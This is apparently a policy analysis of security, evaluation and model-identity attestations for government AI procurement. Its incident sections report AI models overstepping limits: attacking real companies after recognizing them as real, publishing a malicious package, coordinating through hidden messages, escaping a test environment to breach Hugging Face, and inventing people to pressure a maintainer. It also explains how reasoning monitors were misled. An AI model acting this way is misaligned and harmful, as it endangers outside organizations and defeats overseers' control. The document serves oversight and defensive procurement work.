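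| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying harder, multi-party authorization |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

A developer could follow the whole SSDF and still be an easy target for a disgruntled employee. The framework belongs to SL2, and RAND left insiders out of that level despite calling them one of the biggest risks there.

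RAND described its levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It considered SL5 impossible at the time, and its experts disagreed more about the higher levels. A few thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels cover only theft, so a developer could meet RAND's SL4 and still have weak protection against tampering. An agency that asks only for a RAND level would therefore leave out tampering, the threat that concerns it most.

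Even a correct rating leaves considerable risk, because "probably" applies to a single operation. If a system has a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. RAND's SL4 attackers can mount more than 100 such operations a year, though not all against one company.

### Later work on standards

Thiergart and colleagues have begun turning SL5 into a standard. Their March 2026 draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It places the weights in enclaves, small isolated zones inside a network that is cut off from the outside. Only approved, signed code can run there, and a physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft even if everything else fails. People need an escort or the highest level of vetting to enter the most sensitive areas. The draft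 covers tampering as well as theft, which makes it a better source of wording for an agency than RAND's levels.

Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, although being named in the acknowledgments doesn't imply endorsement. The project aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so no developer should attest to meeting the draft today. The draft also leaves important questions open, such as whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

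Government work is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers to lay the groundwork for NIST guidelines. The July draft covers the computing environment but leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to other work. NIST (2026) plans to finish its whole series of overlays in 2027 if it has the resources, but has given no separate date for the one for AI developers. In the meantime, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and documenting where AI hardware needs something different. That seems sensible for an addendum too, since federal assessors already know those controls.

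Research know-how is also worth stealing, and a person can pass it on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five similar levels for protecting it. An attestation about weights doesn't cover this know-how, and most agencies have little reason to ask about it.

### What Anthropic says it does

Anthropic's published documents show how hard it is to turn a developer's own security statements into something an officer could sign.

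Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3 and published a list of the planned security controls in October 2024. To reach the weights, an employee would need a hardware security key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. The plan also included fake weights to lure intruders. A drafter could turn most of this into statements an officer could attest to, but Anthropic labeled the plans non-binding, so the officer would have to confirm which controls the company put in place.

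Anthropic has also narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 covers. The standard originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025, the month it first deployed models with ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. A buyer who saw only the name "ASL-3" would not have known about the change. An attestation that cites a developer's own security level should give the version and date, and write out the exclusions.

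In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It adds that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The statement is candid, but an officer couldn't attest to it without defining "most" and "highly".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research or replace rare experts in designing biological weapons. The company promises less for its own models, planning to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to fund research on stronger security. A reader could easily mistake the recommendation for a description of the company's own security. An earlier version of the policy committed the company to pausing development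 if it couldn't put the required protections in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

The roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, also lists unfinished work. Anthropic aims to have complete, central records of its critical development work by 1 January 2027, so its officers presumably couldn't attest to such records today. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation slows work, though without matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a specific set of weights, which could help detect tampering.

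It is hard to say how well developers as a group protect their weights. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, had to estimate developers' security levels because nobody states them publicly. The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. A developer that allows this does not meet SL2.

### Leaks and unauthorized access

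In two of the best-known leaks of model weights, the company had already shared the weights with outsiders. Meta's first Llama model leaked online in March 2023, and Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models in January 2024. An attestation that covers only the developer's own servers would not address this kind of leak, so attestations should also list the copies that partners, customers and cloud providers hold.

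Most incidents reported in 2026 concerned the use of models. That spring, contractors for Anthropic's vendors obtained an access key and used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They took no weights or customer data and did not reach the company's core networks.

The same article describes a larger gap that involved no break-in. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where people rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. A main reason to protect weights is to stop people from using a model without its safeguards, and these people could partly do that through an approved channel. Anthropic could have truthfully attested to every control in the table above during that time. An agency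 worried about misuse should therefore also ask who can use the model with its filters off.

Access controls on the weights don't prevent distillation, in which a competitor imitates a model by training another one on its outputs. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Xint found a flaw in how OpenAI's systems condense long conversations. The flaw let them move records of a model's reasoning to another model, which could make distillation cheaper.

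AI models can also be attackers. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as a kind of insider threat, but their first draft has no measures specific to such models.

The absence of a reported theft is weak evidence that weights are safe. Capable intruders often go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the top state operations they know of never become public. An officer can attest that the company has found no theft, as long as the statement also describes how the company checked.

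### A list of controls or a level of attacker

A reviewer can check a list of controls, but the list may miss the weakest point. As RAND points out, thieves can take a less secure copy of the weights, however well the developer protects the others. A developer could truthfully attest to encryption, multi-party authorization and constant monitoring of its main storage while a researcher keeps the same weights on a laptop. The list therefore needs to include an inventory of copies, and the inventory has to define what counts as a copy, since every server that runs the model also holds the weights in memory.

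Attesting to a level has the opposite problem. Consider this sentence:

> "Example Corp protects the weights of Example-2 at RAND Security Level 4."

A statement that Example Corp protects its weights at SL4 addresses what the buyer wants to know, but the officer has no good way to check it. RAND doesn't certify anyone, and experts disagree about which measures SL4 requires. Even a theft might not prove the statement false, because Example Corp could argue that the thief was more capable than the attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

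A better attestation gives the controls as facts and the attacker as a design goal, then adds the result of a test:

> "On 1 November 2026, there were nine stored copies of the weights of Example-2, including those held by other companies. Annex E lists them. During October, 34 people could use the weights through the interface described in the annex, four could copy the files and six could change them. The logs show 120 requests to copy or change the files. A second employee approved 118 of them in advance, and the annex explains the other two. Example Corp designed these controls to stop criminal groups and employees acting alone, but not employees working for a foreign government. From 5 to 23 October 2026, the testers named in annex F tried to copy the weights, starting with an ordinary engineer's account. They failed but reached a server that held one of the copies. Example Corp closed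 that route on 26 October."

The two missing approvals and the partial break-in make this statement more credible, because few companies have perfect records. Still, a few testers working for three weeks can show that a system is weak, but their failure to break in is little evidence that it would withstand an intelligence agency working for years. The addendum should require the developer to state the testers' budget, starting access and time, so that the buyer can judge how hard they tried.

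The framework that the U.S. Congress ordered in section 1513 may eventually determine how strongly military suppliers must protect model weights, since its security requirements must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks of theft or tampering.

### Keeping the details from attackers

A detailed attestation could help a thief decide where to start. Anthropic gives this as one reason for redacting its public roadmap, and shares the full text with its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. The concern is reasonable, but it applies to some details much more than others. Knowing that two people must approve each copy of the weights is of little use to an attacker, unless the attacker also knows their names and can try to bribe one of them. Names, locations, software versions and unrepaired weaknesses belong in a confidential annex.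 The signed statement can usually include the number of people with access and the kinds of attackers the protections aren't designed to stop.

An assessor with a security clearance can examine the annex at the developer's premises and report to the agency without taking copies. The Common Form already allows an approved assessor's report in place of a signature. Anthropic has also shared confidential material about a model with METR, an independent evaluator, which received an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In May 2026, METR used unpublished material to review another Anthropic report, but that review concerned automated research rather than the security of the weights (METR, 2026).

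This arrangement makes the assessor a target too, and RAND lists vendors with access to sensitive information among the routes for stealing weights. The agency also has to trust the assessor's judgment about evidence it can't see. It can reduce that problem by choosing the assessor itself and by requiring a short unclassified report that lists the systems examined, the tests performed and anything the developer declined to show.

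## Stating how the model was evaluated

An officer can truthfully attest to how a company tested its model and what it found, but not to the model's safety, which no set of tests could confirm. A detailed record of testing is still useful to a buyer. It should cover where the tests ran as well as the results, because in 2026 models from four leading developers attacked real organizations during cybersecurity tests.

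### The profile's tasks on testing

A developer can largely decide for itself how to comply with the AI profile's three tasks on testing. Under PW.8.1, it decides whether to test for vulnerabilities that earlier reviews missed and, if so, how. Booth and colleagues list several methods that suit models, including red teaming, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would. Under PW.8.2, the developer designs and runs the tests and documents the results. It should test every model, but only "in accordance with the organization's code testing policies", so a company with an undemanding policy has little to do.

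RV.1.2 covers the search for vulnerabilities after the first round of testing. Booth and colleagues recommend testing models "frequently", relying mainly on automation, and auditing them periodically. They don't say how often, so an addendum should set an interval in days or months.

Like the rest of the profile, all three tasks cover only security, so an agency that also cares about accuracy has to ask for accuracy tests explicitly.

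### What makes the statement informative

The obvious source for an evaluation statement is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, for example, includes two benchmarks of a model's ability to find new software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An officer could reduce such a card to one true sentence:

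> "Example Corp evaluated the cybersecurity capabilities of Example-2 before release and published the results in its system card."

A buyer can't tell from this whether the tests were hard or how the model did. The statement needs seven details:

- Which version the developer tested. Developers test many versions on the way to a release, and results for an early one may not hold for the one on sale.
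- Which tests it ran, and how many times. If a model does something harmful in one run in 10,000, a series of 100 runs has about a 1% chance of showing it.
- How hard the testers tried to draw out the ability, which researchers call elicitation. This includes the tools and time the model had, and whether its safeguards were on.
- Who ran the tests, who paid them and what access they had.
- What they found, with separate figures for each model.
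- What the developer fixed, and whether it tested the fix.
- What will trigger a retest.

Elicitation can greatly change a result. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during one hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. A buyer needs clearly labeled results both without safeguards, which are a better guide to what someone who stole the weights could do, and with them, which are closer to what an agency's own staff will see.

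Separate figures for each model matter because an average can hide a bad result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 runs, or 8%. But nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, a rate of 21%, and the other was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

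Booth and colleagues recommend repeating the tests when a developer retrains the model or adds data sources. An agency should also treat changes to the system prompt, tools or filters as reasons to retest, since OpenAI's result suggests that these can matter a great deal even when the weights stay the same.

With these details, the statement might read:

> "From 3 to 21 August 2026, Example Corp tested version 2.1 of Example-2 for its ability to break into computer systems. It gave the model each of the 200 tasks in annex G ten times, with misuse filters off and a limit of 12 hours per attempt. The model solved 46 tasks at least once. A testing company paid by Example Corp chose 50 more tasks and ran them under the same conditions, and the model solved 14. With the filters on, it solved three of the 250. Example Corp changed the filters on 2 September and repeated the tests with them on,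 and the model solved none. Example Corp will repeat all the tests within 14 days of retraining the model or changing its system prompt, tools or filters."

This statement is much less flattering than the first, and a buyer should trust it more. Its last sentence is a promise, so the agency should also put it in the contract.

### The tests that reached real systems

The Common Form requires a company to separate and protect its development environments. Booth and colleagues include test environments among these, and rate the task of separating each environment (PO.5.1) as high priority. This is sensible because a model in a hacking test is probably one of the riskiest programs a developer runs. Testers instruct it to break into something, usually after turning off the safeguards that customers get.

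Most of the 2026 incidents occurred in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. In one exercise, a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. Irregular had checked the company's name but missed a little-known real domain that matched it, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The environment was also connected to the internet by mistake, and in a few runs models attacked the real company.

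After OpenAI disclosed a break-in of its own on 21 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, which it published on 30 July. In September it added a fourth, from January. In every case, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

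- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name in four separate runs. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognized the target as real in all four runs, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To open an account, it first tried to get a phone number and the money to pay for one. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to enter that company's database.
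- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The first search missed the January incident because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In July, an officer could have truthfully attested that the company had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, but not that there were only three incidents. A statement about findings should therefore describe the search that produced them.

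Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures and wrote that Claude had believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. In re-runs, Mythos 5 kept attacking even when researchers made the evidence clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An attestation should describe a model's behavior without including claims about what it believed.

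Three other developers had similar incidents at Irregular. OpenAI learned of one on 29 July. According to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability at another company, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and that Google did not confirm this until September. Gemini reportedly took no information.

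In the incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, by contrast, the models broke out of an environment that OpenAI ran itself. The models could install software through Artifactory, an internal package server with limited internet access. In May, agents that were supposed to work alone during training runs began leaving one another messages on the server. They also found a way to make it send requests to the internet for them. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a server outage in early July didn't know about the messages or what they meant. Staff rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed.

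By 8 July, the agents were online and exchanging messages again. Many were stuck on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved, and they searched for the answers. They used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. An OpenAI alert led to their discovery on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion.

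In AISI's incident, the government tester had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' filters. Between 25 and 28 July, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused.

### Which commitments the incidents put in question

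| Incident | Commitment most in question | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | Separated environments; monitoring | The connection was open, and the January incident went unnoticed until August |
| OpenAI, Meta and Google models at Irregular | Separated environments | Models reached the internet from a test meant to be closed |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Separated environments; monitoring and incident response; protection of credentials | Agents escaped, staff did not escalate early signs, and agents read stored secrets |
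| AISI's test | Any statement about controls on outside testing | AISI allowed internet access and had no live monitoring built for the test |

An officer who signed the Common Form during these months may have signed truthfully, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open, and the form requires statements only "to the best of my knowledge". A developer could also argue that a contractor's test environment isn't one of its own. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described its tests as running in "a highly isolated environment", a phrase an officer could have signed in good faith. The addendum should expressly include contractors' environments and require the developer to attest that it checked the separation, rather than that the environments are generally separate.

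A list of every connection would have been more useful. It would have included the package server, and a reader could have asked what else that server was connected to.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside testers that a drafter could adapt. Testers should block internet access by default and verify the block before every evaluation. They should have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution, since models given an impossible task tend to look for answers outside the permitted limits. Prompts should state what the model may attack and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

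An attestation needs similar detail about monitoring. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. Its four incidents involved seven runs, and a random 1% sample would have about a 7% chance of including at least one of them. Even a 10% sample would miss all seven almost half the time. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, was "taken aback" that developers weren't watching in real time. Irregular's reply, in effect, is that real-time monitoring is hard because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to carry out. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run.

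The kind of monitor matters too. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. AISI caught its incident by noticing unusual network traffic, which a model can't explain away. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. It found that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. A developer could therefore truthfully attest that it "monitors its models" without monitoring its riskiest tests.

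A statement about the test environment might read:

> "Before each of the 14 test series in annex H, Example Corp or its contractor tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment and failed. The annex lists every connection between the environment and other systems. During every run, a program checked the model's actions and network traffic. The program stopped six runs, and the annex describes each one."

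### Who else can vouch for the testing

Besides reading the developer's account, an agency can seek information from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and tests models for the US government. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the announcement later disappeared from the department's website. An agency should ask CAISI directly whether it tested the version on offer and what it can share.

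AISI has unusually good access for an outsider. As a trusted testing partner, it can switch off developers' misuse filters and see what a model can do without them. It can also publish unflattering results. It disclosed its incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it, and named both models. But it does not test on behalf of American buyers, and the configurations it tests differ from the products those buyers would use.

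Developers have also let private evaluators investigate the incidents. METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the behavior of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face incident and published their own report. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

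These evaluators can check things that an agency can't, such as whether a developer left out a bad test run, but their reports may not cover the version or the risk that matters to a particular buyer. A delayed report could also arrive after the agency has awarded the contract. The developer should attest to which outside reports exist for the model, which version each one covers, and whether the developer required redactions or requested a delay. It should also state the subject of anything it redacted. An agency could reasonably give a report less weight if the developer removed the section on monitoring.

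### When the developer chooses the tests

The most common objection to evaluation statements is that developers choose the tests. They also decide how many times to run them, what counts as a pass and when to stop. A developer could leave out a test that its model fails and still make a truthful attestation about the others.

An agency can make it harder for a developer to hide failed tests by requiring it to deposit its test plan before testing starts, much as it would deposit the hash of a data manifest. The developer then attests to the result of every test in the plan, including those it abandoned. The developer could still write an easy plan, so the agency or an outside evaluator should choose some of the tests. The evaluator should keep those tests secret until it runs them, because a developer can train a model to do well on tests it knows.

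Outside testers can also be short of time. The developers who hire Irregular typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. An agency should ask how long the testers had, since thousands of runs in three days leave little time to read the transcripts.

Developers do publish results that look bad. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that tests of its upcoming Astra model could not rule out critical capabilities in hacking. That disclosure is weaker evidence of candor than it seems, because warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its ability. Anthropic's September results are harder to read as advertising. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Anthropic models still did so about 30% of the time.

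A developer may fail to think of the right test, as well as choosing convenient ones. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real and had no solution within bounds. An agency choosing the tests would probably have missed this too. Anthropic has now added such an exercise, but other gaps are likely.

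The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat an evaluation statement as a passing grade, but a weaker reason to do without the statement. A buyer who knows exactly which tests a developer ran can see which are missing and, if the contract includes GSA's clause, run some of those itself.

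## Tying the statements to one particular model

An evaluation statement about Example-2 is useful only if the agency gets the model that Example Corp tested. The name doesn't guarantee this, because a developer can keep one name through many versions, and an attacker can give the same name to a different file. If the agency receives the model's files, an attestation that lists their hashes solves the problem with almost no extra work. If the agency only uses an online service, it has no files to hash, and the best evidence is a report from the chips that run the model. Producing these reports no longer slows the service much, but someone with physical access to the machines may be able to fake them.

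### Hashes

If the agency's copy of a file has the hash given in the attestation, it is identical to the file the officer described. The match doesn't show who made the file or how. The agency also needs to get the hash from somewhere an attacker can't change it. Someone who can replace a file on a download page can probably replace the hash beside it, so a hash in an attestation the agency already holds is much safer.

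A model usually comes as a folder containing the weights, configuration files, and a template that arranges the user's message in the format the model expects. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates and similar files, which developers often leave out when they sign a model. Signing and checking the whole release prevents the attack, so an attestation should list every file.

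Hashing adds little time if the server does it during the download. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, tested this on 140 gigabytes of files, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, while a separate pass afterwards lengthened the process from 37 minutes to 57. Kliukovkin also notes that someone with access to the server could alter the files after the check, so the agency should restrict that access or repeat the check.

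### Signatures

Under task PS.2.1 of the AI profile, the developer gives buyers the information they need to check a release's integrity, such as hashes or digital signatures. A signature also identifies the signer, because the developer signs with a private key and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a standard format for signing models. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025), a program hashes every file in the release, lists the hashes and signs the list. The signature goes in a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model.

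Developers can sign with their own long-lived keys or use Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account and gets a short-lived key. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes how Sigstore ties this key to the signer's identity and records the signature in a public log. The signer therefore has no permanent key that could be stolen. But anyone can get a valid signature in their own name, so the attestation has to state which identity the agency should expect.

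A valid signature can also belong to the wrong version of a model. Kliukovkin warns that an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older model signed by the same developer, perhaps one with a known flaw. The attestation should therefore give both the signer's identity and the hashes.

Few developers seem to sign the models they post on public hubs. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million commits, or uploaded changes, made in 2023 on Hugging Face, the largest hub. About 1,240 were signed, and Hugging Face marked only 296 of those signatures as valid, about one for every 6,800 commits. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) had earlier found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories.

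Both counts predate OpenSSF's format and cover signatures on individual changes rather than whole models, so the share may have risen. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its catalog since March 2025. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Google's hub Kaggle has adopted the format too.

Requiring signatures seems to make them much more common. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, makes signatures mandatory, and 97.1% of its files from 2023 had one. An agency can create the same incentive by putting the requirement in the contract.

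### Signed records of production

A signature on the finished files doesn't show which training run produced them. In-toto, an open framework, adds a signed record of each step with the hashes of its inputs and outputs. Because one step's output is the next step's input, a reviewer can follow the hashes from the released weights back to the data manifest and notice if a step is missing.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies that a record of a software build should cover the system that ran the build, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components used. It also grades how rigorous the process is.

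These records protect well against mistakes, such as releasing weights from the wrong run, and against anyone who alters a file after the system has recorded it. They protect less well against a dishonest developer, because the developer controls the system that writes them. A buyer who doubts the developer would still need someone to re-run parts of the training.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. If researchers discover that a public dataset has been poisoned, an agency with complete bills for all its models can quickly find which ones used it. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for models and datasets. A bill ties those facts to a particular model only if it includes hashes of the model's files and is signed.

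An AI bill of materials can be valid but nearly empty. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman generated bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models with a tool that reads their public pages. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and even that overstates how informative the bills were. Every bill had the fields that the format requires, but only 39% named a dataset and only 211 bills had a meaningful description of the model. An agency that asks for "an AI bill of materials" could receive a file like these, so the addendum should list the fields the agency wants.

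A more reliable approach is to have the training system write the bill of materials during the run. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that does this. Users submit data, a starting model and settings, but can't run their own code. The platform trains the model, hashes everything, and produces an in-toto record and a signed CycloneDX bill. Generating the bill took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether training took 13 seconds or 231.

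Vandendriessche and colleagues trained small models on a single machine with a consumer graphics card. Larger files take longer to hash, but Kliukovkin's separate pass over 140 gigabytes took 20 minutes, which is trivial compared with weeks of training. The ban on custom code is a bigger obstacle because developers of leading models write their own training software. They would probably have to run such a platform themselves, and the buyer would lose the neutral observer that makes the bill credible.

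### Hardware attestation

A hardware attestation is the only one of these methods that covers the model while it is running. It works in four steps:

1. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. The operator can set it up to include the weights and the system prompt.
2. The agency sends a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the number with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
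4. The agency, or a verifier it trusts, checks the signature and compares the hashes with an approved list.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies this to a public agency that uses a model to help score grant proposals. The agency first commits to the approved hashes in a public log. Each evaluation produces a signed record that links the applicant's document, the model, the scoring rules and the output. If a rejected applicant appeals, the appeal board can check that the declared model processed the actual proposal, without seeing the weights. Bicakci's system is only a design, but Microsoft's Azure already offers a language model service with a public list of approved model, software and prompt versions.

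The hardware protection now slows servers only modestly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the performance of one server with eight B200 chips when the protection is on and off. With it on, the server ran models 1% to 3% slower when well configured and 30% to 40% slower when badly configured. Training slowed by 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor. They did not measure how long the reports take or test whether the protection holds.

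In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Scher and Thiergart gave a feasibility rating of "medium" to proving that a developer trained, tested and deployed the same model, and expected this to take one to four years. One obstacle was that the protection worked only on single NVIDIA H100 chips, and the largest models need more than one. The later eight-chip results suggest that this obstacle is gone. Scher and Thiergart also doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state.

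SecurityWeek reported that researchers had developed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. An attacker can extract the keys that sign attestation reports, then run AI software without any protection while the reports still look genuine.

The attack requires physical access to the machine. That makes it harder for a stranger, but an agency checking a developer's claims may be relying on reports from machines in the developer's own building. The reports are more convincing if the machines belong to a cloud company with no stake in the result, or to the government.

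### One model from training to government use

Suppose Example Corp uses all five methods for Example-2, and the agency runs the model in a government cloud:

1. From March to June 2026, Example Corp's training system signs in-toto records of pretraining. They contain the top hash of the data manifest and the hashes of the base weights.
2. In July, the system signs a record of fine-tuning. The inputs include the base weights from the first step, and the outputs are the 14 files of version 2.1.
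3. On 3 August, the testers hash the 14 files before they begin, and include the hashes in their report.
4. On 1 October, Example Corp signs the list of hashes in OpenSSF's format and issues a signed bill of materials with the same hashes.
5. On 1 December, the officer signs the attestation, with the list attached.
6. On 2 December, the agency's server downloads the files, checks the signature and compares the hashes with the attestation. It loads the model only if everything matches.
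7. Each time the server starts, its chips report what they loaded, and the agency's verifier compares the report with the same list.

A mismatch also helps to locate the problem. If the hashes from July and August differ, for example, the testers evaluated some other version. The attestation itself needs only a short passage:

> "This attestation applies only to version 2.1 of Example-2, which consists of the 14 files listed with their SHA-256 hashes in annex I. Example Corp signed the list on 1 October 2026 under the identity release@example.com. Annex I also contains the signed records of pretraining and fine-tuning."

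(SHA-256 is a common way of computing hashes.)

### Deciding what to let in

Someone has to decide what happens when evidence is missing. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that every model must pass before an organization trains, fine-tunes or deploys it. The gate checks two sets of claims, both tied to the model's hash:

- Training claims cover the data, the code, the software environment, the training settings, the hardware, and the run's dates, logs and outputs.
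- Release claims cover the model's identity, its file format, any code packaged with it, scan results, a summary of evaluations, and the permissions it needs.

The gate verifies the signatures and scans the files. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons. In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run hidden code. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. If the model's files then try to contact an outside server during a trial run in a sealed environment, the gate can block the model.

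Tan and colleagues have not yet measured any of this. They plan to test which attacks the gate catches, how much delay it adds, and how often it stops harmless models. The last question could be the most important, because if signatures on public hubs are still as rare as in 2023, a strict gate would quarantine nearly everything a team downloads, and tired reviewers might start approving models without checking them.

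An agency that buys a few models under contract can require a signature on every one. Kliukovkin argues that a missing signature should stop a model from loading, because an attacker who can replace the files can also delete the signature. A system that only warns about a missing signature does not protect against this attack.

### Online services, frequent updates and compressed copies

Most agencies use a model through an online service and never hold its files, so they can't check a hash of them. Testing the model's answers is a poor substitute. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the outputs of four models from those of compressed copies. The classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. Asking a model what it is doesn't work well either, since the operator can instruct it to give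 another name.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a more sensitive test, with questions that a dishonest provider would find hard to recognize as a test. The buyer needs an authentic copy of the model for comparison, so the test is useful when a cloud company serves an open-weight model but not when only the developer holds the model.

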